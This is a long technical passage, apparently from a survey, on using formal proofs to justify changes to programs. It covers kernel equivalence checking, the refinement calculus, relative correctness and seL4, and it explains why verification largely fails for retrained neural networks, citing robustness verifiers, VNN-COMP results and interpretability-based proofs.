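The strictest response is to require the faster program to produce identical bits. This rules out most regrouping but still allows changes to how threads move data and wait for each other. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) used a verifier to find unnecessary waiting in 95 kernels and removed 37.7% of the synchronization points that the kernels executed, which made some kernels up to 15% faster. Removing a wait doesn't change the arithmetic, so the rounding should stay the same. Identical bits matter most in training, where each step starts from the result of the last, so a tiny difference can grow until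 two runs produce networks with different parameters.

### Proofs about kernels

Proofs about kernels must also deal with data races, in which one thread writes to a memory location while another may be using it, so the result depends on timing. If a kernel has no races, its threads give the same result in any order that respects where they wait for each other. A checker can therefore choose one convenient order, run the kernel on symbols instead of numbers, and compare the resulting formulas with those of the reference program.

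Volta, Driscoll and colleagues' checker, works this way. It proved kernels for matrix multiplication and attention equal to simpler versions over the reals, taking less than three minutes for each comparison. It handles only kernels with fixed array sizes and a fixed number of threads. SentryWard, which also needs fixed sizes, covers newer GPUs on which data transfers continue in the background. It verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations, typically in about 15 seconds, and flagged possible errors in 64. Its findings led to fixes in four widely used libraries.

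*Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether two programs are equivalent. The programs can be written in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, or Triton, a language for writing kernels. The tool reduces both programs to formulas about single numbers and passes them to the solver Z3. It proved 16 KernelBench kernels equivalent to their originals and confirmed bugs in two kernels that had passed numerical tests. The method suits code without loops.

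Agents can also write Lean proofs about kernels. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which experts first check a formal description of the GPU and its instructions. For each new kernel, Lean checks that there are no races. An agent then reorganizes the long list of instructions into loops, proves that this doesn't change what the kernel computes, and proves by induction that the loops compute the same function as the PyTorch original. GLM 5.3, a language model, completed the proofs for 10 of 12 single-operation kernels in Nvidia's low-level language PTX. Opus 5.5 completed the proofs for all five harder kernels, reading an average of about 107 million tokens (words or parts of words) per kernel.

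LARK also rejected all 42 kernels that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately broken. It verified nine of ten production kernels and found a race in the tenth, which was harmless because the kernel discarded the value it had read. However, Zhang and colleagues first had to alter the meaning of nine of the ten kernels slightly, for example by reading a 64-bit index as 32 bits, so the theorems apply to the adapted versions. The theorems also don't cover rounding or rule out writes beyond the end of an array. The trusted base includes Lean descriptions of the PyTorch operations, which an agent wrote and which have been checked only by tests.

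### Rewriting the computation graph

Larger gains can come from reorganizing several operations together. Many language models divide a row of numbers x by a value r computed from that row, then multiply the result by a matrix W. Since

(x / r) W = (x W) / r,

a program can start the multiplication before it has finished computing r, and read x only once. Tensor-graph superoptimizers search for such rewrites automatically. (A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions.) TASO, from 2019, uses random inputs to find pairs of small graphs that seem to agree, and then proves each pair equivalent from a list of hand-written laws. Mirage, a later system, also searches over ways to divide the work inside a kernel.

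Mirage can check a candidate by running it and the original graph on the same random whole numbers, then comparing the remainders of their results after division by a prime p. Working with these remainders, called finite-field arithmetic, involves no rounding, so regrouping a sum never changes the result. Suppose an optimizer wrongly replaces (x + y)² with x² + y². The results differ by 2xy, so if p is 227, the remainders match only when x or y is divisible by 227, which happens for 0.88% of random inputs. The chance that five independent tests all miss the error is about one in 19 billion.

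More generally, two different polynomials whose difference has degree d agree on a random input with probability at most d/p. Ordinary random tests have no such guarantee. The fingerprint test must draw its inputs after the optimizer submits its candidate, or the optimizer could construct a wrong program that agrees with the original on those inputs. The method also needs special rules for exponentials, and it can't handle operations that pick the larger of two numbers, because finite fields have no useful ordering.

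Mirage can use a rule-based proof instead. Comblik, Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues chose this option when they adapted Mirage to a Huawei chip in *How Well Does Graph Superoptimization Transfer?* (2026), because computing fingerprints on the main processor was too slow. As with Denali's axioms, the rules limit which rewrites the system can accept. In one configuration, the adapted system's kernel for the combined division and multiplication ran 7.7 times as fast as one written by a language model, but its largest plain matrix multiplication took almost three times as long as a hand-written version.

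PEC proves rewrite rules correct for ordinary programs, and TensorRight (2025) does the same for rewrite rules on tensors of any size and any number of dimensions. It calculates how many dimensions it has to check for the proof to hold for any number, then gives those cases to an SMT solver. It proved 115 of 175 rules from XLA, Google's compiler for neural networks.

### Drafting text with a smaller model

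A language model normally writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. In speculative decoding, which researchers at Google and DeepMind introduced in 2022 and 2023, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. That pass takes about as long as producing one token, because the GPU spends much of its time loading the large model's parameters.

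Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x, and q(x) the small model's. If we kept every drafted token, x would appear with probability q(x), which may be too often. Suppose we keep it with probability a(x). It then appears with probability q(x)a(x), which must not exceed p(x). The largest a(x) that satisfies this is

a(x) = min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

Drafting now supplies x with probability min(p(x), q(x)), which leaves a shortfall of max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The shortfalls add up to the probability R that we reject the draft, since both equal 1 minus the sum of min(p(x), q(x)). After a rejection, we therefore draw a token with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x))/R. The total probability of x is

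min(p(x), q(x)) + R × max(0, p(x) − q(x))/R = p(x).

Here is an example with three possible tokens, in which R is 0.2:

| Token | Large model, p | Small model, q | Kept from draft | Added after rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| fish | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

After the first rejection, we discard the rest of the draft. Each token has the correct distribution given the tokens before it, so the whole text has the correct distribution too. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, one pass of the large model produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens on average. The 1 is the token that the large model adds after a rejection or at the end of a fully accepted draft.

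The theorem holds for any small model, so developers can retrain or replace the small model without a new proof, but it assumes exact probabilities. Checking several tokens at once can change the order of additions inside the large model, so in practice the distribution stays the same only up to rounding error.

### Enlarging a network without changing its outputs

Developers sometimes enlarge a partly trained network instead of training a larger one from scratch. Function-preserving expansion, which a 2015 method called Net2Net made popular, does this without changing the outputs. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, 2x), and outputs 6h. We can copy the unit and split its outgoing weight, which makes the output 2h₁ + 4h₂. Since h₁ and h₂ both equal h, the output is still 6h for every x. The same algebra works for a unit in a network of any size.

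The networks stop agreeing once training continues. Suppose both see the input x = 1, for which they output 12, and the correct answer is 11. Training moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. With squared error and a step size of 0.01, the updates are:

| | Original network | Enlarged network |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 |
| After the step | 1.94 × 5.98 ≈ 11.60 | 1.98 × 1.98 + 1.96 × 3.98 ≈ 11.72 |

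A proof gate could accept the expansion because the outputs stay equal over the reals. That reason does not extend to the training step, although the extra units are useful only if training changes them.

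## Can a change in behaviour be proved acceptable?

Training a network, fixing a bug and adding a feature all change what a program does, so a proof of equivalence can't justify any of them. A proof can still show that the new behaviour stays within limits set beforehand. CompCert and Alive2 rely on a relation of this kind, called refinement, which lets a compiler settle choices that the source language leaves open. The refinement calculus, which Ralph-Johan Back introduced in his 1978 doctoral thesis, applies the same idea to both programs and specifications. Back and von Wright (1997) recall in *Refinement Calculus* that the calculus attracted little interest until about 1987, when Carroll Morgan and Joseph Morris began to publish similar work.

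### What a program guarantees

The calculus builds on an idea of Dijkstra's. Let q be a condition on a program's final state, such as x ≥ 0. The weakest precondition wp(S, q) describes every starting state from which program S is certain to finish with q true. For the program x := x − 1, which lowers the whole number x by 1, we find it by putting the new value of x into the condition:

wp(x := x − 1, x ≥ 0) = (x − 1 ≥ 0) = (x ≥ 1).

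Program T refines program S, written S ⊑ T, if

wp(S, q) implies wp(T, q) for every condition q.

So T guarantees whatever S guarantees. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) gives an example in which S may halve x if x is even, and may divide x by 3 if x is a multiple of 3. For x = 6, S can return 3 or 2. For x = 7, neither case applies, and S guarantees nothing, not even that it will finish. Let T halve x if x is even and otherwise divide it by 3, rounding down. T refines S, although it always returns 3 for x = 6, where S could also return 2, and returns 2 for x = 7, where S guarantees no result.

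### Laws for refining a specification

We can calculate with specifications in the same way if they have weakest preconditions too. Morgan and colleagues write w:[pre, post] for "if pre holds at the start, finish with post true, changing only the variables w". Its weakest precondition is

wp(w:[pre, post], q) = pre and (for all values of w, post implies q).

If pre holds, the specification guarantees that the program finishes and that its result satisfies post. It guarantees nothing else, so we can count on q only if q follows from post.

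Suppose we want some position of the number 7 in a list a. The specification is

i:[7 occurs in a, i is a position in a and a[i] = 7].

If the list is 7, 3, 7 and we count positions from 0, the program may return 0 or 2. It may change only i, because otherwise it could write a 7 into position 1 and return 1.

Two laws follow from the formula for wp:

- **Weaken the precondition.** If pre implies pre′, then w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre′, post].
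- **Strengthen the postcondition.** If post′ implies post whenever pre held at the start, then w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre, post′].

The law about preconditions holds because the formula requires pre to be true and uses it nowhere else, so replacing pre with a weaker pre′ makes the formula true in at least as many cases. For the law about postconditions, suppose pre holds and q follows from post. Since post follows from post′, q also follows from post′.

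We can strengthen the postcondition from "some position of 7" to "the first position of 7". We can also use both laws to require the answer −1 when the list contains no 7. The original specification didn't cover that case, so the new requirement doesn't violate it.

A third law introduces a loop:

w:[inv, inv and not G] ⊑ while G: w:[inv and G, inv and 0 ≤ V < V₀]

Here inv is an invariant, G is the condition for continuing, V is a whole number that depends on the program's variables, and V₀ is its value at the start of a pass through the loop. Every pass must keep the invariant true and lower V without taking it below zero. The loop therefore stops, and when it does, the invariant still holds and G is false. Morgan and colleagues prove the law by induction on a bound for V.

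They use such a loop to derive this search, here for the number 7:

```
i = 0
while a[i] != 7:
    i = i + 1
```

The invariant is that i is a position in the list and that a 7 occurs at position i or later. It holds for i = 0 because the precondition is that the list contains a 7. If a[i] is not 7, a 7 must occur at i + 1 or later, so the invariant still holds after each pass. If the list has N numbers, V is N − i, which falls by 1 with each pass. When the loop stops, a[i] = 7.

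This program returns the first position, but the proof doesn't use that fact. A search from the end of the list would return the last position and would also refine the specification.

Now suppose the reference is the old program, which returns the last position. For the list 7, 3, 7, it guarantees i = 2, but a program that returns the first position gives i = 0. Changing to the first position therefore doesn't refine the old program, although it did refine "some position".

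### Refining a part inside a whole

Let F(S) be a larger program that contains S. If S ⊑ T, then F(S) ⊑ F(T), so we can refine one part without proving anything new about the rest. This works because the usual ways of combining programs are monotonic, which means that stronger guarantees for a part never weaken the guarantees for the whole. For example, if U runs after S, then

wp(S; U, q) = wp(S, wp(U, q)).

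S must reach a state from which U guarantees q. If T refines S, then whenever S is certain to reach such a state, T reaches one too.

Morgan and colleagues show that some language features break this rule. The programs "x := 0; y := 1" and "y := 1; x := 0" are equivalent as long as x and y are different variables. If a procedure call makes both names refer to the same variable, the first program leaves it at 1 and the second at 0. Anyone who replaces parts separately therefore has to know that the language rules out such cases, or check for them.

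### Why a finished program leaves no room

The only refinements of a deterministic program that always finishes are programs equivalent to it. Let S be such a program, let f(s) be the state it ends in when started from s, and let T be any refinement of S. S guarantees that a run from s ends in f(s), so T must guarantee this too. This holds for every s, so T always ends in the same state as S.

Back and von Wright prove the corresponding theorem in their calculus, where refinement between such programs is the same as equality. *Theory Deterministic_Processes*, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, formalizes a similar result for CSP, a notation for communicating processes. In CSP, the deterministic processes are the ones that no refinement can change.

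The argument assumes that T is a program a computer could run. The calculus also contains "miracles", such as the specification [true, false], which requires a program to finish in a state where a false statement is true. This miracle refines everything, because a false condition implies every other condition, but no program can implement it. Morgan and colleagues keep miracles because they simplify derivations, much as negative numbers simplify arithmetic, although a derivation that ends in a miracle has failed to produce a program.

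An existing program is therefore a good specification for a change in speed and a very restrictive one for a change in results. It leaves room only where it promises no result. The 8-bit loop for 1 + 2 + … + n never finishes for n = 255, so under the definition above a replacement could return any number there. (CompCert's theorem is stricter, because it counts running forever as a behaviour to preserve.)

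Any further room has to come from a looser specification, which somebody must write and defend. This is harder than it looks. Back and von Wright specify a square root r of a number x, with tolerance e, by the condition

−e < x − r² < e.

Suppose a specification requires a square-root program to return a number r whose square is within e of x. For x = 2 and e = 0.01, the program may return 1.414 or 1.415, whose squares are about 1.9994 and 2.0022, so an update could switch from one to the other. But the specification also permits −1.414, since it doesn't require r to be positive. An update that returns −1.414 could be correctly proved to refine the specification and still cause a program that uses the result as a length to fail.

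Each refinement can also narrow the choices left for later ones. After we refine "some position" to "the first position", we can't refine the result to "the last position". A gate that compares each version with the one before would make the first choice permanent. Comparing every version with the original specification avoids this, but a later version may then break a caller that relies on the first position, even though the specification never guaranteed it.

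### Correcting mistakes

A bug fix is not a refinement of the buggy program if that program finished with a definite wrong answer. *Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) uses a weaker relation that allows such fixes. A deterministic program's competence domain is the set of inputs on which it finishes with a result that a given specification allows. A new program is more correct than the old one if its competence domain includes the old one's and at least one more input.

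In one of their examples, a program counts the letters, digits and other symbols in a text. An early version recognizes only capital letters, and the next also recognizes lowercase ones, so the letter count for "Ab" changes from 1 to 2. The new version doesn't refine the old one, because the old one guaranteed a count of 1 for that text. But it is correct on every text that the old one handled correctly, and on many more.

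T refines S exactly when T is at least as correct as S with respect to every possible specification, including absurd ones such as "count one letter in 'Ab'". The fix can be accepted when the two programs are compared against one chosen specification instead.

If a program becomes more correct, its success rate can't fall, whatever the mix of inputs. But its success rate can rise without it becoming more correct. Benabdelali and colleagues consider the task of returning a number between s² and s³. A program that always returns 0 is right only for s = 0. One that returns 2s³ − 3s² + 2 is right only for s = 1 and s = 2. The second program succeeds on twice as many inputs but isn't more correct, because it gets s = 0 wrong. Replacing the first with the second would raise a test score that counts successes, but a requirement to prove relative correctness would rule out the change.

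For deterministic programs, the relation does not restrict what the new version does on inputs that the old program got wrong. The new version may replace a harmless wrong answer with a dangerous one and still count as more correct. If some mistakes are worse than others, the specification has to state which ones the program must never make, and a separate proof has to rule them out.

### Changing how a program stores data

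A new program may also store its data in a different form. For example, an old program might store a set of numbers from 0 to 7 as a list, while the new one stores it in a single byte, where bit k is 1 exactly when k is in the set. Their memory contents never match, so we need a relation between the two forms, as in a compiler's simulation proof. We then show that each operation, started from related states, gives the same answer in both programs and ends in related states. To add 5, for instance, the old program puts 5 in the list and the new one sets bit 5 to 1. This method is called data refinement, and Kim and colleagues use it when they relate a C array and a Rust array to the same abstract list.

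If the byte stays hidden inside a module, callers receive only the results of its functions, so proving ordinary equality of those results is enough. Ye and colleagues point out that equality is no longer enough when the new form appears in a type that other code uses. The proof then needs a refinement relation between the old and new types.

Data refinement can also settle choices that the specification leaves open. Suppose the set has an operation that removes and returns some member. The list version returns the newest member, and the byte version returns the smallest. If a user adds 5, 2 and 7 in that order, the list version returns 7 and the byte version returns 2. Both refine an abstract set that may return any member, but neither refines the other. To prove that one can acceptably replace the other, we need the abstract set as the specification.

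Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing gave a similar rule for object-oriented programming in 1994. Any property that can be proved of all objects of a type should also hold for objects of its subtypes, so that a program written for the type works with the subtypes too. An operation in a subtype may accept more inputs and promise more about its results. A bag may return any of its items, so a stack, which returns its newest item, and a queue, which returns its oldest, can both be subtypes of a bag.

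Liskov and Wing also restricted how an object may change over time. For example, if a type of set can only grow, a program that has found 5 in the set can rely on it being there later. A subtype that adds a delete operation could break this program, even if the program never calls delete and all the old operations stay the same, because another user of the same object could delete 5.

Back and von Wright's version of the calculus distinguishes choices made by the user from choices made by the system. A refinement may remove system choices and add user choices. A new menu option counts as a refinement because a user who wants an old result can still choose it. This lets even a deterministic program gain some features. The reasoning applies to a single user who makes all the choices, whereas Liskov and Wing's rule deals with objects that several users share.

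### The cost of a large refinement proof

One example of this kind of proof is for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which programs run and what memory they may use. In 2009 seL4's developers reported that they had proved in Isabelle that about 8,700 lines of C refine an abstract specification of the kernel. The proof goes through an intermediate specification detailed enough to run.

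The abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any program that is ready. The intermediate specification gives a definite rule for picking one. The developers could change that rule, and so change which program runs, without violating the abstract specification. They would still have to prove that the new code follows the abstract specification.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. About 11 of those 20 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The step from the abstract specification, which describes the kernel loosely, to the intermediate one, which sets out a definite design, took almost 8 person-years. The step from there to C took less than 3.

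Later changes could also take a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but proving the changed kernel correct took about a person-year. These figures predate AI agents that write proofs, and the six-week port of CompCert suggests that such proofs now take much less work. Making proofs easier to write does not settle whether the scheduler should be free to pick any program.

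### When a refinement reveals a secret

Refinement doesn't preserve some desirable properties, such as secrecy. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and its specification is "output any bit". If the program chooses its output independently of the secret, the output reveals nothing about it. But "output the secret bit" is also a valid refinement, because the specification allows any bit.

| Secret | Outputs that the specification permits | Output after refinement |
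|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

Researchers call this the refinement paradox. The order defined by wp preserves conditions that we can check on one run at a time, such as "the output is a bit", but secrecy depends on comparing runs. An output of 1 reveals nothing as long as the program could also have produced it if the secret were 0. Refinement may remove possible runs, and here it removes the ones that kept the secret hidden.

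One reply is to state secrecy as a hyperproperty, a term that Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced in 2008 for a condition on a program's whole set of runs. Some hyperproperties still hold after refinement. One example is the requirement that any two runs with the same public input have the same public output, whatever the secrets are. Refinement only removes runs, so it can't create a pair that violates this. The specification "output any bit" already fails the requirement, because it allows different outputs for the same public input, so its author would have to write a more definite one.

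The seL4 developers had to do this when they later proved that their kernel prevents secrets from leaking between separate programs. They removed from the abstract specification any open choices that those programs could observe, including which program the scheduler would run. Leaving that choice open had allowed for future changes, but an implementation could also have used it to leak information.

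Another reply is to restrict the refinement order. Morgan later developed a version that tracks which values of a secret an observer still considers possible, and a refinement may not rule any of them out. After "output any bit", both 0 and 1 remain possible, but after "output the secret bit" only one does, so the calculus rejects replacing the first with the second. It also rejects some other steps that ordinary refinement allows, which makes derivations harder.

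The problem arises partly because "any bit" can mean either that the implementer is free to choose the bit or that the program must choose it at random. If we mean the second, we can specify a fair coin toss that is independent of the secret. A program that outputs the secret then violates the specification, because its output is always 1 when the secret is 1. A program that always outputs 0 also violates it, although it reveals nothing about the secret.

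## Why does proof fail for most changes to what a system has learned?

AI systems improve mainly through training, which changes the skills held in their parameters. Suppose developers retrain an image classifier to recognize cats more reliably, and a proof gate requires a proof that the new network is better. The old network can't serve as the specification, because it makes the mistakes that retraining should correct, and nobody can write a formal definition of "contains a cat" to use instead. The new network also has to be right about photos that people haven't taken yet, and analyzing the program can't reveal what those will be. Even a precisely stated property can be hard to prove, because the network's millions of trained parameters have little structure that a short proof could use.

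Removing one of these obstacles leaves the others in place, though some learned systems avoid most of them.

### When the old network is the standard

A deterministic program that always finishes can be refined only by an equivalent program, so a gate that required the new classifier to refine the old one would reject every correction. It would also reject most changes meant only to reduce the computation or memory a network needs, because most of these change its behaviour too. For example, quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits, and pruning removes connections, usually those with small weights.

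Suppose a network scores an image as 0.74 × 1 = 0.74 for "cat" and 0.66 × 1.1 = 0.726 for "dog". If we round the weights 0.74 and 0.66 to 0.7, the scores become 0.7 and 0.77, and the answer changes to "dog".

Researchers therefore try to prove that two networks f and g agree within a tolerance ε:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a chosen region.

Another option is top-1 equivalence, defined in *CEG4N* (2022), which requires only that both networks rank the same answer first.

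Even the easiest case, proving that two identical networks are the same, was hard at first. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that among leading verifiers for single networks, one could never do it and another timed out after several hours. If a tool bounds each network's output separately and finds that both lie between 0 and 2, it can conclude only that they differ by at most 2. ReluDiff analyses the two networks together and bounds the difference between them directly. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened these bounds and made such proofs many orders of magnitude faster.

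Developers often retrain a network after pruning it, which moves it further from the original. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) required the two networks to agree only where the reference network is confident. This let them prove guarantees for large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen inputs.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proved that establishing whether two networks agree within a tolerance is coNP-complete in general. A single input on which the networks differ by more than the tolerance refutes agreement, but no known method always confirms agreement quickly. For exact equality, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives a fast method for networks with one hidden layer and proves the problem coNP-complete for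 any fixed larger number of hidden layers.

These proofs can justify replacing a network with one that takes less compute, but they can't show that the new network's answers are better. If the new classifier gives the same top answer as the old one on every image, it repeats every mistake. A tolerance on the scores allows some answers to change, whether the changes are corrections or new errors.

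### Writing down what a cat looks like

Without the old network as the standard, the gate needs a specification of the right answers. For cats, the best available standard is human judgement, which nobody has turned into a formula. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. For a photo that a person has labelled "cat", this means the network must answer "cat" for every image whose colour values all lie within ε of the photo's. If ε is 2/255, each value may change by up to two of its 255 steps.

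This property is precise, and it matters because tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an ordinary network give a wrong answer. But the proof doesn't cover a second photo of the same cat from another angle, because that photo lies far outside the permitted range. Robustness also doesn't show that a network can tell cats from other things, since a network that answers "cat" to every image is robust around every photo of a cat.

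Language raises the same difficulty. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based partly on questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains them. A verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Even if it succeeds, the box may leave out a paraphrase nobody thought of or include a sentence with a different meaning.

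### From tested inputs to new ones

A network's accuracy on a fixed test set is easy to prove. If we run it on 1,000 labelled photos and it gets 930 right, the record of that computation proves that its accuracy on those photos is 93%.

To say anything about new photos, we have to assume that the test photos are independent random draws from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the measured accuracy is off by t or more:

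P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For n = 1,000, the right side equals 5% when t is about 0.043. So with 95% confidence, the true accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of 93%. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 74,000 photos. If developers test 1,000 candidate networks on the same 1,000 photos and want the guarantee to hold for all of them at once, the margin grows to 7.3 points.

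The inequality is a theorem, but it assumes that new photos come from the same source as the test photos, which is an empirical matter. If all the test photos show cats in daylight and users start sending photos taken at night, the calculation gives no guarantee for the night photos. If the true accuracy on the original source is 93% and 20% of new photos come from elsewhere, overall accuracy could be as low as 0.8 × 93% = 74.4%, because the system might get all the photos from elsewhere wrong.

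*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows how an agent can lose the ability to learn reliably from its data even when it has a valid proof that each change is an improvement. The agent changes itself only when it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility, a score that may depend on its performance on a finite set of data. In one example, the agent separates two kinds of points with a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility. With a high enough degree, the polynomial can fit any labels for the points the agent has seen, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify new points correctly.

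They prove that guarantees covering every possible source of data still hold exactly when the capacity of the whole set of predictors the agent could reach has a fixed limit. Capacity is, roughly, the largest number of points that the predictors can label in every possible way. As a safeguard, they propose a statistical test that accepts a change only if it improves performance on separate data by a minimum amount and keeps capacity under a cap. The test still assumes independent examples from one unchanging source.

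### Why trained networks are hard to reason about

Some useful properties, such as local robustness, need neither a definition of a cat nor a sampling assumption. The remaining problem is to prove them. Many networks consist of weighted sums and units that replace negative numbers with 0, called ReLUs. Here is a tiny example:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, −x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds shows only that y is at most 2. If we split the problem by the sign of x, one of the two units is always 0 and the other is at most 1, so y is at most 1. With n such units, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. The best verifiers compute quick bounds first and split only where those bounds are too loose, a method called branch and bound.

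No known method avoids exponential work in every case. Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given kind of output is NP-complete, as *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) proves a similar result for a single attention head, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, when only two tokens vary.

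These results can't fully explain why proof fails. Deciding whether two ordinary programs are equivalent is even harder, since it is undecidable in general, yet proofs of equivalence often succeed because they can follow the reasoning that led someone to rewrite the program. Training changes a parameter because the change reduces errors on examples, so a proof has no such reasoning to follow.

The winning verifier in the 2026 VNN-COMP competition, α,β-CROWN, still settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had only two or three layers. Their creators had shrunk them to make verification feasible, and the models classified only about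 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

One benchmark used networks that developers had trained to make robustness easier to prove. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Permitted change | Network | Correct on original images | Proved correct under every permitted change | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
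| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At both settings the wider network is more accurate on the original images but has fewer proofs, so a gate that counted proofs would reject it. At 2/255 it may have fewer proofs only because of the time limit, since the verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for the wider network.

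The result also depends on the verifier being correct. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, even though the networks themselves run with rounding.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

If trained networks do contain structure, finding it should make proofs shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using methods that try to work out the algorithm a trained network carries out. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all and establish the exact accuracy.

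Each network's attention gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network then copies what it attends to. If an input contains 20 and 21 once each, 21 gets about 77% of their combined weight.

Gross and colleagues used this structure to avoid trying every input. Because attention forms a weighted average, they could prove that the network is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler ones. Each simpler input contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. For more compact proofs, they also replaced parts of the network with approximations and assumed worst-case errors.

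| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use approximations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proof based on simpler inputs takes about four million times less computation than trying everything, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points, because the explanation doesn't fit the network exactly and the proof has to allow for whatever the explanation misses. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 10, but a proof that can't show why they cancel must allow for a sum of 100. Approximating each matrix in one part of the network separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude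 above the real error, so the resulting accuracy guarantee was worthless.

Later work has not overcome this problem. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Its proofs ran three times faster than trying every input, but they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks.

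People had to design those proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all layers of a model with one shared list of features. The method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers of a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, but the errors were too large for any useful guarantee about the whole model.

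The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts estimates in place of proofs, so it does not have to assume the worst about every error. Even so, according to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest network that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They do not fully understand a network with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports more success with large networks, but only untrained ones.

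### Learned behaviour that can be proved

Controllers for physical systems are the strongest counterexample to this pessimism. Engineers can often state what a controller must never allow, such as a collision, as a condition on a few numbers like position and speed. A verifier can then check every state within given limits, so the proof doesn't depend on a random sample.

One VNN-COMP benchmark covers nine control tasks. Each comes with a safety certificate, a function that marks out a set of states. The verifier must prove that every state in the set is safe and that one step from any of them stays in the set. By induction, as with a loop invariant, a system that starts in the set never leaves it. For example, if each step halves a cart's distance from the centre of a track, a cart that starts within one metre of the centre stays within one metre.

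Developers can retrain such a controller and verify the new version against the same safety condition, even if it steers quite differently. So a proof gate can accept some changes to learned behaviour, as long as the proof only has to show that the new controller is safe. Checking whether it also flies more smoothly or saves fuel requires a separate specification or a measurement.

The networks in this benchmark have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and each state consists of two to six numbers. The proof also depends on a description of the physics. In another benchmark, on the stability of a small drone, that description is itself a neural network trained to approximate the drone's real equations of motion. To apply the result to a real drone, we would also need a bound on the approximation error.

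When a system's input comes from a camera, it is again hard to specify what an image shows. In a benchmark for taxiing aircraft, a second network generates the runway images that the controller receives. The verifier can then vary the plane's position and heading instead of thousands of pixels, but its proof covers only the generated images, not images from a real camera.

For some other tasks, such as theorem proving, a program can check each answer, so developers can retrain the network without proving anything about it. They still have to measure how well it finds proofs.

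### Will better tools widen the range of proof?

There are reasons to expect progress. AI agents can now write proofs far longer than people would attempt, so a proof about a network may not have to be short. Agents can also build verification tools. Developers used Anthropic's Claude Code to create the verifier Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organizers recorded no incorrect results. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, and researchers may find explanations of networks that leave less error to bound.

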